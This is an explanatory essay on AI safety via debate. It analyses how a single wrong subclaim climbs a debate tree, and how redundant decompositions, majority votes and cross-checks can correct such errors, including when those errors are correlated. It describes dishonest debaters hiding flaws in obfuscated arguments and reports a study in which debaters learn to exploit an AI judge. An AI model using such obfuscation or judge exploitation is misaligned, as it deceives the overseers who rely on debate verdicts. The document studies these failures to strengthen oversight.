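# Using several decompositions and consistency checks to correct errors inside an AI debate tree

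## What is a debate tree, and how does one wrong subclaim reach the top?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge, who knows less than they do and has little time. The judge picks a winner, and that verdict becomes the training signal, so each system learns to do whatever wins debates. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the idea in *AI safety via debate*. It depends on the conjecture that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and a judge can reward correct answers to questions well beyond the judge's own ability. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting.

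In machine learning, "debate" can also refer to methods in which several models discuss a question in rounds and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods from debate with a judge, which is what the word means in oversight research.

The main constraint is judges' time. In *Writeup*, their 2020 account of trials with human debaters at OpenAI, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues allowed judges at most ten minutes and wanted them to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time. Nobody can follow an argument of several thousand steps in ten minutes, so recursive debate shows the judge only part of the argument. One debater, the proponent, defends a claim and breaks it into subclaims. The other, the opponent, attacks it. They choose one subclaim to dispute, and the proponent breaks that down too. They repeat this until they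 reach a statement small enough for the judge to decide directly, and that ruling decides the debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. The proponent has written a large change to a program and claims that it is correct. The opponent, acting as code reviewer, objects that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The proponent traces the function on that input to show that the value is right. The opponent picks out one step of the trace, a call to an outside library, and denies that the library function behaves as the proponent says. The proponent cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the production environment runs a different version from the one documented. The judge now only has to look up the installed version, without reading the rest of the change.

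### The parts of the tree

The debate tree is everything the two debaters could have argued about: the claim at the top, its subclaims, their subclaims, and so on. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the parts of the tree. A decomposition is a set of subclaims together with a combining rule, a function that turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim above them. The rule must return the correct answer whenever all the subclaim answers are correct. If one of them is wrong, whether the result is still correct depends on the rule.

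The simplest rule is "all must be true". Li and colleagues also discuss "most must be true". Their example is a statistical assumption that a reader would accept if most of the correct published papers in a field supported it.

The width, q, is the number of subclaims in one decomposition, and the depth, d, is the number of levels below the top. A leaf is a subclaim at the bottom, which the judge decides without further argument. A full tree has q^d leaves. The software debate went down three levels, from the change to one function, then to one step, then to one fact about a version.

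A set of debate rules works only if it has both completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest proponent of a true claim can win, whatever the opponent tries. Soundness means that an honest opponent can beat the proponent of a false claim. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the honest proponent of a true claim to win with probability at least c, and the proponent of a false claim to win with probability at most s, where c is above one half and s is below it.

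### One path through many

A tree of width 10 and depth 6 has a million leaves, but a debate through it involves only six choices and one ruling. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published in 2025 by the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how to evaluate the whole tree by constructing every breakdown, following every subclaim to the bottom, and calling a judge at every leaf. The team says this would take a prohibitive amount of computation and treats debate as a way to speed it up. A normal debate therefore evaluates a single leaf and infers the verdict on the top claim from it.

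Irving and colleagues use an analogy with the board game Go to argue that a single debate can be evidence about the whole debate tree. The best opening move in Go depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations, but one game between strong players is evidence about that tree because each player chooses the moves that hurt the other most. The argument depends on the players being strong, because if the opponent can't tell which branch contains the flaw, the path the debate takes is not much better than a random sample.

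In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocol, the proponent instead writes out the entire argument, the opponent can point to a bad step, and the judge checks only a fixed number of steps. This leaves the judge very little work, but someone still has to produce all the steps, and for a large tree that is the work debate was meant to avoid.

### How an error climbs

Barnes and colleagues illustrate their rules with a toy debate about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. When pressed, the debater claims five primes up to 10, when there are four, and then two primes between 5 and 10, when there is only one, the number 7. This last error reaches the top of the tree because the counts are added together, so one extra prime in a subclaim makes the total too high by one, even if the other counts added to it are correct.

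If a claim is true only when all its subclaims are true, a single false leaf makes the subclaim above it false, which makes the next one false, and so on to the top. This happens even if every other leaf is true. In the software case, a wrong library version means a wrong return value, which makes the function faulty and the change incorrect.

Small error rates therefore add up quickly. A true claim with width 3 and depth 4 has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 leaves, all of them true in this example. If a judge ruled on every leaf and got each one wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 81 right would be 0.99⁸¹, or about 44%. The top claim comes out true only if every ruling is right, so the judge would reject this true claim about 56% of the time.

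| Position in the tree | Leaves underneath | Chance that a true claim comes out false |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 1 | 1.0% |
| One level up | 3 | 3.0% |
| Two levels up | 9 | 8.6% |
| Three levels up | 27 | 23.8% |
| Top | 81 | 55.7% |

To bring the figure at the top down to 5%, the judge could afford to be wrong on only about one leaf in 1,600.

In an actual debate, the judge rules on only one of the 81 leaves. If the debaters chose their path at random, the judge would be wrong in 1% of debates, however large the tree. But the opponent helps choose the path, and an opponent who can predict which leaves the judge will get wrong can steer the debate to one of them. At least one such leaf exists in 56% of such trees. This assumes the judge's mistakes are stable, since nobody can predict a momentary slip of attention. The chance of a wrong result on a true claim therefore ranges from 1% to 56%,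 depending on how well the opponent knows the judge's weaknesses.

One percent is not a pessimistic assumption. In *Debate update*, a December 2020 report on debates about physics puzzles, Barnes and Christiano drew parts of some honest argument trees. Each tree already had around 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. To side with the honest debater at the leaves, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they call "probably unreasonable".

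### Where wrong answers come from

A wrong answer can enter the tree when a debater makes an honest mistake, when a debater hides a flaw on purpose, or when the judge gives a wrong verdict on a leaf. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another.

Honest mistakes are the mildest case, but they can still make an honest debater lose. A programmer, for example, can write a correct change and then explain it badly. In a puzzle about icebergs described by Barnes and Christiano, the honest debater had the right answer, supported by a tree of more than 20 claims. The argument needed rebuilding because the debater had not thought hard enough about which quotations would be available to support one particular claim, and expected to lose if the judge ruled on it.

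The judge's errors are separate from flaws in the debaters' argument. UK AISI lists good human input separately from the assumption that debaters cannot win with flaws too hard to find. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. Debate does not reliably correct a judge's errors, at least when the judge is a language model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared judges' accuracy before and after a debate. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, although that drop narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

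Training can make this worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of models that learn from an AI judge's feedback, found some benefit from debate. But it concludes that, with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the designers restrict them. Debaters who learn this are like the opponent in the 81-leaf example, who knows where the judge goes wrong.

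### Flaws that nobody can find

A flaw that a debater hides on purpose threatens soundness. Suppose the top claim is false, and the proponent has arranged the argument so that exactly one of the 81 leaves is false. An opponent who knows where the false leaf is wins easily, but one who has to guess among three subclaims at each of four levels finds it in one of 81 debates on average.

Barnes and Christiano found that real debaters, even capable ones, cannot be relied on to know where an argument goes wrong. In what they call an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong and that the argument must contain a flaw, but neither can find it with any feasible effort. The formal results of Irving and colleagues assume that debaters have unlimited computing power, so an opponent would seldom have to guess where the flaw is.

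Their simplest illustration comes from cryptography. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. Fast tests can show that x is not prime without revealing a factor, and no fast method of finding the factors is publicly known. A dishonest proponent claims that x has no factors other than 1 and itself. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, the proponent splits the range from 1 to x into q intervals and asserts, for each one, that it contains no such factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these subclaims is false, but can't tell which without knowing roughly where a factor lies. So the opponent guesses, the proponent splits the chosen interval into q smaller ones, and the process repeats. At the bottom of the tree, the judge almost certainly checks a number that does not divide x, and rules for the dishonest proponent.

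Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool anyone for long, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. But it worried them that they could build similar arguments for every physics question they were studying. They also describe a way to do this in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks an unrelated statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of the two is false, and anyone unsure about A can't tell which. The debater can then use a variant of this step to split each subclaim in two, so that every false subclaim has exactly one false child. After ten levels, the tree has 1,024 leaves, only one of which is false.

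The flaw doesn't have to be so contrived. In the earlier trials, Elizabeth Barnes played both sides of a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes. Barnes was confident that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes, playing the honest side, could not say where that argument went wrong.

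Ruling against every long argument in which the opponent merely suspects a flaw would not help, because true claims often need long arguments too, and a dishonest opponent can always say there must be a mistake somewhere. Honest and obfuscated arguments look nearly the same to the judge, since every step the judge checks in the honest one is correct and so is almost every step in the obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that one can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not overturn its conclusion.

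Two remedies might make the debate more robust. First, a proponent could support the same claim with several separate decompositions, whose number is the redundancy, k. For the software change, these might be a trace through the code, a set of tests, and a comparison with an older version that works. A wrong subclaim then spoils one line of support, and a vote among the lines may still give the right answer. The second remedy is the cross-check, which tests whether answers given in different places in the tree can all be true together. The obvious answers to compare are those about sibling subclaims, which support the same claim. If the trace assumes one version of the library and the proponent ran the tests against another, there is an error, even if nobody can yet say where. Barnes and colleagues already used a related method, cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy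 of the other debater. Both remedies require extra work because they take the debate off its single path.

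## How much do several decompositions correct if their errors are independent?

When a claim is supported by several decompositions, we need a rule for combining their verdicts into one. How well a rule works depends on whether the decompositions tend to fail together. All the figures below assume that errors are independent, meaning that a wrong verdict from one decomposition does not change the chance of a wrong verdict from another. This assumption is optimistic, since the same debater usually writes all the decompositions and the same judge reads them.

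### Three rules for combining verdicts

Suppose a decomposition of a false claim holds up 20% of the time (the false-accept rate) and a decomposition of a true claim fails 10% of the time (the false-reject rate). The proponent offers three decompositions. The judge could accept the claim if at least one holds up, if at least two do, or only if all three do.

| Rule | False claim accepted | True claim rejected |
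|---|---|---|
| One decomposition, no vote | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three suffices | 48.8% | 0.1% |
| A majority of three decides | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three must succeed | 0.8% | 27.1% |

Under "any", the judge rejects a false claim only if all three decompositions fail, which happens 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, so the judge accepts it the other 48.8%. Under "majority", the judge accepts it if exactly two hold up (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%) or all three do (0.2³ = 0.8%), for a total of 10.4%. Engineers use the same calculation for machines with spare parts, and *Fault Tolerant Computing* (Malaiya, 2020) gives the general formula. If each of k decompositions independently holds up with probability p, the chance that at least m of them do is the sum, for i from m to k, of C(k, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(k − i), where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the k decompositions. Setting m to 1 gives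 "any", k gives "all", and the smallest whole number above k/2 gives "majority".

The "any" rule hurts soundness because it gives a dishonest proponent extra attempts, and the judge only has to accept one bad argument for the proponent to win. With five attempts the judge accepts a false claim 67% of the time, and with ten attempts 89%. If half of all claims are true, the judge is wrong about 24% of the time under this rule, compared with 15% for a single decomposition.

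"Any" is still the right rule in some cases. A mathematical claim needs only one valid proof, so other failed attempts are no reason to reject it. The rule works there because a checker almost never passes a bad proof. Suppose the false-accept rate is 0.1% and the false-reject rate is 40%, which might describe a proponent who often fails to find a proof. With five attempts, "any" accepts a false claim 0.5% of the time and rejects a true one 1% of the time, while a majority vote rejects a true one 32% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future protocol could require machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and keep debate for the fuzzier ones. A designer who did this could reasonably use a different rule for each kind.

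The "all" rule has the opposite problem. If every decomposition requires all its subclaims to be true, then requiring three decompositions of three subclaims each is the same as requiring one decomposition with nine subclaims, so the extra decompositions only add places where a true claim can fail. The rule is especially likely to reject true claims that have only one good argument. Suppose the trace through the software change fails 10% of the time, but the tests are patchy and the older version is a poor match, so each of these fails 60% of the time even though the change is correct. Under "all", the judge rejects the correct change 86% of the time. A majority vote rejects it 41% of the time, still far more than the 10% for the trace alone. Adding weak arguments to a good one can therefore make an honest proponent lose the debate, even when the judge requires only a majority.

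Majority voting over equally good decompositions reduces both kinds of error. With five decompositions, the false-accept rate falls to 5.8% and the false-reject rate to 0.9%. The best rule depends on how bad each kind of error is. If half of all claims are true, the figures in the table make "all" preferable to "majority" once accepting a false claim is more than about 2.5 times as bad as rejecting a true one. "Any" is preferable only if rejecting a true claim is more than about 14 times as bad as accepting a false one. In training by debate, a false accept rewards a system for a wrong answer, so a designer might well tolerate more false rejects to get fewer false accepts.

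### When a majority makes things worse

A majority vote is useful only if the individual verdicts are right more often than wrong. This is the condition in Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a paper on groups of small language models, places among the oldest quantitative results on collective ability. As the number of independent voters grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches one if each voter is right more than half the time, and zero if each is right less than half the time.

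For three voters who each err with probability η, the majority errs with probability 3η² − 2η³. The vote removes a smaller share of the errors as η rises. An error rate of 1% falls to 0.03%, 10% falls to 2.8%, and 30% falls only to 21.6%. At 50% the vote changes nothing, and 60% rises to 64.8%. *N-Modular Redundancy*, a set of engineering course notes, gives the same warning about hardware, where a single unit is more reliable than three units with a vote if the units are poor enough.

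Taking the majority of several independent debates reduces errors only if each debate finds the flaw more than half the time. An opponent who has to guess which of 81 leaves is false finds it about 1.2% of the time, so a single debate misses the flaw 98.8% of the time and a majority of three misses it 99.95% of the time.

### Where to put the vote

In the earlier example, a judge who errs on 1% of leaves and rules on all 81 of them rejects a true claim about 55.7% of the time. Building three complete trees for the claim and taking the majority result raises this error rate to 58.5%, because each tree is wrong more often than right. With nine trees it would be about 64%.

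With a 1% error rate per leaf, voting at the top reduces errors if each tree has at most 68 leaves and increases them if each has 69 or more. One level down, a subclaim with 27 leaves comes out wrong 23.8% of the time, and a vote among three separate trees for it would reduce that to 14.3%.

The errors in this example are also nearly always rejections of true claims, because the tree requires every subclaim to be true. If the top claim were false because of one false leaf, the judge would accept it only after getting that leaf wrong and the other 80 right, which happens about 0.45% of the time. It is therefore better to accept the top claim if any tree supports it than to require a majority. With three complete trees, this rule rejects the true claim 17% of the time and accepts the false one 1.3% of the time. These figures assume that the judge rules on all the leaves of every tree.

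Voting lower in the tree is usually better, because it corrects errors before they accumulate. If the judge has three independent pieces of evidence for each leaf and follows the majority, the error per leaf falls from 1% to 0.03%, and the error at the top falls from 55.7% to 2.4%. This takes 243 rulings, the same number as three complete trees.

One round of voting at the leaves would be nearly enough if they were the only source of error, but a debate can also go wrong further up. The proponent may break a true subclaim into pieces that don't support it, even though the judge is right about every piece. The tree has 40 claims above its 81 leaves (27 + 9 + 3 + 1), and each has to be broken down. If each breakdown also fails 1% of the time, the debate still gets the top claim wrong 35% of the time when voting is used only at the leaves.

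A vote at every level deals with this. The proponent supports each leaf with three pieces of evidence. Each claim one level up gets three separate decompositions, each with its own leaves and evidence, and the same happens two and three levels up. If every decomposition is valid, the vote at the leaves reduces the error rate from 1% to 0.03%. A claim that needs three such leaves is wrong about 0.09% of the time. A vote among three separately supported versions of that claim reduces this to 0.00024%. The next claim up needs three of these and is wrong about 0.0007% of the time. By the top, the error rate is about two in a billion billion. If decompositions also fail 1% of the time, the error rate at the top settles at 1.1%, nearly all of it from the final decomposition, which is not put to a vote.

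| Where three-way votes take place | Pieces of evidence | Error if only leaves fail | Error if breakdowns fail too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 81 | 55.7% | 70.4% |
| At the top, among complete trees | 243 | 58.5% | 78.9% |
| At the leaves only | 243 | 2.4% | 34.7% |
| At every level below the top | 6,561 | negligible | 1.1% |

The second column shows how much evidence is needed. Each of the four rounds of voting triples the evidence needed below it, so every original leaf needs 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 pieces of evidence, and the whole tree needs 6,561.

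### Von Neumann's unreliable machines

This way of controlling errors is older than AI debate. In lectures given in January 1952 and published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann asked how to build a machine that computes reliably from parts that sometimes fail. His basic part, the "majority organ", takes three inputs and outputs the majority value. It also malfunctions with a small probability ε, independently of everything else.

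He compared an ordinary logical step with a majority vote among three copies. In an ordinary step, the three inputs carry different information, and one wrong input may be enough to spoil the result. If each input is wrong with probability η, the output can be wrong with probability up to ε + 3η. That is larger than η, so a long chain of such steps eventually produces meaningless output. In a vote, the three inputs ought to agree and their errors are independent. At least two must be wrong to make the majority wrong, so the output error is at most about ε + 3η², which can be less than η if ε and η are small. He therefore put a vote among three copies after each logical step to correct errors before the next one.

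Voting cannot help if the parts fail more than one time in six, and repeated voting then brings the result closer to a coin toss. His full construction, in which logical steps and votes alternate, needs a failure rate below 0.73% per part, and at most 0.41% to keep the final error down to 2%. A single part always produces the final output, so the machine can never be more reliable than that part. The 1.1% in the table above is the same limit, applied to the breakdown of the top claim.

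Von Neumann called the procedure "impractical". Each additional step in the longest chain about triples the number of parts, so a chain of μ steps needs about 3^μ parts. Ten steps would need about 59,000 parts, and twenty about 3.5 billion.

His alternative, multiplexing, replaces every wire with a bundle of N wires carrying the same message. A bundle counts as "yes" if nearly all its wires are on and as "no" if nearly all are off. After each operation on bundles, a "restoring organ" takes votes within small groups of wires, which pushes a mostly-on bundle closer to fully on. In the version he analysed most closely, each original part becomes about 3N parts, and that number no longer grows with the depth of the chain. But N has to be large, and the wires have to be shuffled between votes. Without shuffling, wires that split off from the same source would end up in the same vote, and their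 errors would no longer be independent.

Computer engineers Lyons and Vanderkulk also use two-out-of-three voting "at a low level" in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, and they assess the effect of imperfect voting circuits.

### The same construction inside a debate

The June 2025 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* applied a simplified form of von Neumann's idea to debate trees. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, the opponent gives a probability for each subclaim instead of choosing one to attack. An honest proponent can be sure of winning only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in those probabilities cannot cause a large error in the conclusion. A long argument in which every subclaim must be true is not stable. The June 2025 version included a theorem (8.3) that one can make such an argument stable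 by adding redundant evidence, provided enough evidence exists.

The evidence has to make a claim "s-supported", which roughly means that each elementary fact in the argument for the claim has s pieces of evidence behind it, and each piece is very likely to be right whatever the other pieces show. In the proof, "very likely" means with probability above 1 − ε/4n, where n is the size of the problem and ε is a small constant. This requirement is slightly weaker than full independence, because the chance that one piece is wrong may depend on the others as long as it stays below ε/4n.

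The construction starts from a claim that a computer could check, given a proof, in a number of steps that is some power of n. The record of that check is a long string of bits. Small formulas at the bottom of the tree test whether each step of the record follows from the one before. The layers above them consist of "all must be true" claims. Each of these claims covers w claims from the layer below, and the single claim at the top is that the whole record is correct. The tree is very wide and fairly shallow, with d layers.

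Next, we rebuild the tree from the bottom, adding majority votes. The proponent supplies k separate pieces of evidence in place of each bit of the record, and the majority among them counts as the bit. The original bottom layer of formulas then works on these majorities. To build the second layer, we make k copies of everything so far, each with fresh evidence, and take a majority among the k copies of every output before feeding it into the next "all must be true" claim. We repeat this for every layer. The finished tree alternates between layers of logic and layers of voting, like von Neumann's machine.

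The proof then shows that the bound on the error rate doesn't grow from one layer to the next. Suppose every claim in one layer is wrong with probability at most ε/4n, whatever happens elsewhere in the tree. A vote among k copies goes wrong only if at least half of them are wrong. By the Chernoff bound, the chance of this shrinks exponentially as k grows, so a suitable k brings it down to at most ε/4nw. The claim in the next layer depends on w such votes. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, w × ε/4nw = ε/4n. The new claim therefore has the same error bound as the claims it depends on, and the same argument applies to the layer above.

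The tree with 81 leaves can be analyzed by combining the Chernoff bound with the union bound. If each of k independent copies is wrong with probability η, the Chernoff bound on the probability of a wrong majority is (2√(η(1 − η)))^k. With η = 1% and five copies, this is 0.031%. By the union bound, a claim that depends on three such votes is then wrong with probability at most 3 × 0.031%, or about 0.09%, well below the initial 1%. With three copies, the same calculation gives 2.4%, which is too weak to show any improvement. The exact error with three copies is also about 0.09%, so the bound overstates how many copies this small tree needs. This doesn't matter for a proof about trees of any size, because the number of copies stays constant as n grows.

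A similar calculation shows stability. If the opponent's probability for each copy is off by up to ε, even after taking the other copies into account, each vote is wrong with probability at most ε/(2w). The w votes together contribute at most ε/2, so the error in the conclusion is at most half the error in the inputs. Without the votes, each layer could multiply the error by as much as w.

The July 2026 revision omits this section and the theorem. It corrects the definition of stability that the theorem relied on, and it leaves open when arguments can be made stable in practice. The half of the proof about error rates under voting uses ordinary probability and doesn't depend on that definition, and it holds for any tree whose evidence meets the condition.

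### What k^d pieces of evidence would mean

Each layer multiplies the evidence needed by k, so every elementary fact needs s = k^d pieces in a tree of depth d. In the theorem, the depth grows only with the logarithm of n, so k^d grows polynomially in n, which is acceptable for a theoretical result. In practice, even small trees need a lot of evidence. With k = 3, the earlier tree of depth 6 with a million leaves would need 729 pieces per leaf, or 729 million in total.

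Nobody would have to examine all the evidence, because the debate still follows a single path. But the theorem requires that the evidence exists and that the proponent could produce whichever piece the debate reaches. That is plausible for some claims, such as the efficacy of a common drug, which may rest on dozens of trials. In the software debate, though, the last question was which version of a library the production environment runs. A programmer could look in the configuration file, check the package manager, or query the running program. It is hard to think of 81 separate ways to find out, and the construction does not test whether the ways offered are separate.

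The extra width also increases the computation an honest opponent may need. In the July 2026 protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound the size of that computation by a formula that contains the factor q · 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, because the opponent may need to consider every combination of answers to them. Supporting each of three subclaims in three ways raises q from 3 to 9, which raises this factor from about 1,500 to about 1.2 billion.

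Voting takes much less computation if all the voters share the same intermediate results. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses a chain of n steps in which a language model works from the previous step's result and never repairs a wrong result later. The model attempts each step several times, and the most common answer becomes the input to the next step. The correct answer must be more likely than each wrong answer by some margin γ, but it doesn't need an outright majority. If each step has at most A possible wrong answers, keeping the chance of any failure in the whole chain below δ requires a number of attempts per step that grows only in proportion to log(An/δ)/γ². With one possible wrong answer and δ = 1%, going from a hundred steps to ten thousand increases the attempts per step by half.

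Voting takes little compute in the chain because each vote settles a step, and every later attempt starts from the winning answer. A debate tree could do the same by keeping a single decomposition of each claim, assessing each leaf and breakdown three times, and taking the majority answer. With 81 leaves and 40 breakdowns, this takes 363 assessments. If each assessment has an independent 1% chance of error, the verdict on the top claim is wrong 3.5% of the time, compared with 70% without voting.

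But repeating an assessment only catches mistakes that the assessor wouldn't make again. If the proponent has broken the claim down badly but convincingly, or the judge has a settled misconception about some leaf, all three assessments are likely to be wrong together. Separate decompositions might catch such mistakes. A test suite and a trace through the code, for example, share few subclaims, so the tests can be sound even if the trace is not. But sharing few subclaims also means more work, because each decomposition needs its own support, and each part of that support needs several lines of its own.

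### Voting when there is no single right answer

In 2016, Paul Christiano proposed a related scheme, called reliability amplification, for a system that solves large problems by combining many decisions of a weaker AI agent. As in a debate tree, if each decision has a small chance ε of going badly wrong, the whole system is much less reliable than a single decision. Christiano's remedy was to run three copies of the agent, let them talk, have each propose an action, and then have all three vote on which proposals they approve of. If one copy goes wrong, the other two can outvote it. At best, this reduces the chance of failure from ε to something proportional to ε².

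Christiano pointed out several reasons this is harder than voting among copies of a calculation. A calculation has one right answer, so the correct copies agree automatically. An open-ended task may have 99 good answers and one bad one. If the good copies each pick a different answer and can't recognise one another's as good, voting can't separate the bad answer from the rest, and the failure rate stays at 1%. The copies also have to be about equally capable, since a much cleverer bad copy could persuade the others. Arguing about proposals also takes time away from the problem.

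Debate avoids part of this difficulty, because every decomposition of a claim ends in a verdict of true or false, and a judge can count the verdicts. The difficulty returns when a task takes several steps. Suppose three agents each have a different plan, and a vote picks one agent's first move. The other two may not know how to continue that plan, so they couldn't take over if the chosen agent failed. Christiano's answer was that the agents would have to agree on a plan that any of them could continue. Voting would then stay useful after the first step, but the agents would all share any errors in the plan.

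## When do separate decompositions fail together?

The voting figures so far are for decompositions whose errors are independent. Errors are not independent when a single cause, such as a dataset that all the decompositions use, can make several of them wrong at once.

### What independent errors are

Two good decompositions of the same claim should usually agree, because both depend on whether the claim is true. Testing whether their errors are independent therefore requires looking at false claims and true claims separately. Suppose each of two decompositions holds up for 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both hold up for 20% × 20% = 4% of false claims. If both hold up for 20%, they are wrong about exactly the same false claims. For true claims, the error is a decomposition that fails.

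Differences in difficulty between claims are enough to make the errors of two decompositions correlated. Suppose neither decomposition holds up for any of the easier half of the false claims, while each holds up for 40% of the harder half, independently within that half. Each then errs on 20% of the false claims, but both err on 8%, twice the 4% that independence predicts.

How different two decompositions look is a poor guide to whether they will fail together. One may only reword the other's argument. Two decompositions with no subclaim in common can depend on the same unstated assumption. Authors who work separately may still make the same mistakes because they learned from the same textbook or, if they are language models, from much of the same training text.

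Suppose a town lowers the speed limit on some of its streets, and a proponent claims that this reduced accidents. One decomposition compares accidents on those streets in the year before the change and the year after. Another compares them with accidents on similar streets where the limit stayed the same. The subclaims differ, but both decompositions take their numbers from the police accident register. The judge can confirm that every number matches the register, but the station responsible for the slower streets filed no reports for the last four months of that second year. Both decompositions therefore show a fall in accidents that may never have happened. A decomposition based on hospital admissions would not have this flaw.

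### What correlation does to a vote

In the extreme case, with probability p, a blind spot makes all k decompositions fail, and otherwise none of them fails. The vote then fails with probability p for any k.

More often, decompositions share only some of their errors. The table below again assumes that each decomposition holds up for 20% of false claims. In the third column, 5% of false claims have a flaw that every decomposition misses. Each decomposition independently holds up for about 15.8% of the remaining false claims, which keeps its overall rate at 20%.

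| Decompositions in the vote | False claims accepted, errors independent | A quarter of the errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 11.4% | 20% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 5.7% | 20% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 5.0% | 20% |

The shared flaw hardly matters with three decompositions, but with 25 the vote fails more than a hundred times as often as it would if errors were independent.

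A standard formula converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. Write 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. If each verdict is wrong with probability η, its variance is v = η(1 − η), and the average of k independent verdicts has variance v/k. If every pair of verdicts has correlation r, the variance of the average rises to v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. An average of n independent verdicts would have the same variance if

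n = k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

As k grows, n approaches but never exceeds 1/r. In the third column of the table, r is about 0.21, so nine decompositions are equivalent to about 3.4 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that number above 4.8. That limit fits the table reasonably well, since five independent decompositions would accept 5.8% of false claims.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. A forum note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, applies the formula to the majority votes that Brown-Cohen and colleagues used to make arguments stable. The note points out that with a correlation of only 0.01, any amount of evidence is equivalent to at most 100 independent pieces.

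The algebra is right, but the effective number of votes can make a majority vote look more reliable than it is. If 100 independent pieces of evidence were each wrong 1% of the time, their majority would practically never be wrong. If instead all the pieces fail together once in 10,000 cases and otherwise err independently, with each still wrong 1% of the time overall, their correlation is about 0.01. The formula then allows up to 100 effective votes, but the majority still fails at least once in 10,000 cases, however many pieces there are. A majority of just nine independent pieces with the same 1% error rate would fail about once in 80 million cases.

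The note also wrongly claims that a blind spot affecting every piece is the worst case for a given error rate and correlation. Suppose nine pieces of evidence are each wrong 1% of the time. A cause that spoils all nine can occur in at most 1% of cases. A cause that spoils five of them, a different five each time, can occur in 1.8% of cases without raising any piece's error rate, and five wrong votes are enough to lose. The correlation is then lower, about 0.49 instead of 1, and the effective number of votes is higher, 1.8 instead of 1, but the vote fails nearly twice as often. With many pieces, the failure rate can approach 2%, twice the error rate of a single piece.

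Errors can also be correlated across the leaves of a single tree, which makes the judge less likely to reject true claims but also less likely to reject false ones. In the earlier tree with 81 leaves, a judge who errs independently on 1% of leaves rejects a true claim 55.7% of the time. If one shared cause produced all those errors, they would fall in the same 1% of cases, and the judge would reject the true claim only 1% of the time. A claim with three false leaves survives only if the judge passes all three, which happens once in a million cases if the errors are independent and once in a hundred if they are fully shared. Correlation therefore removes much of the protection the judge gets from a false claim having several flaws.

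### Separately written programs

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification and the system follows the majority output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. The method costs about N times as much as writing one program, so for a long time mainly builders of safety-critical systems were interested in it.

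The benefit of N-version programming depends on separately written programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They ran 27 versions of one program, written independently at two universities, on a million test cases. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than independence predicts. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some critics of misstating what the two had done.

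The experiment shows that separate authorship is weak grounds for multiplying the programs' error rates together. In 2000, Littlewood wrote in *The use of proof in diversity arguments* that claims of independence between the failures of different versions "are not believable". Even so, several programs with correlated failures can still outperform a single one.

Testing cannot easily show that decompositions fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify it as an axiom. Even at modest reliability, testing for independence requires many cases. If two decompositions are each wrong 1% of the time, independence predicts that both are wrong once in 10,000 cases.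 An experimenter who checked 30,000 claims with known answers and found no joint errors could conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the joint rate was below about one in 10,000.

According to Shape of Code, language models have made programs so easy to write that people are again experimenting with many implementations of one specification. If a single model writes them all, they no longer have separate authors.

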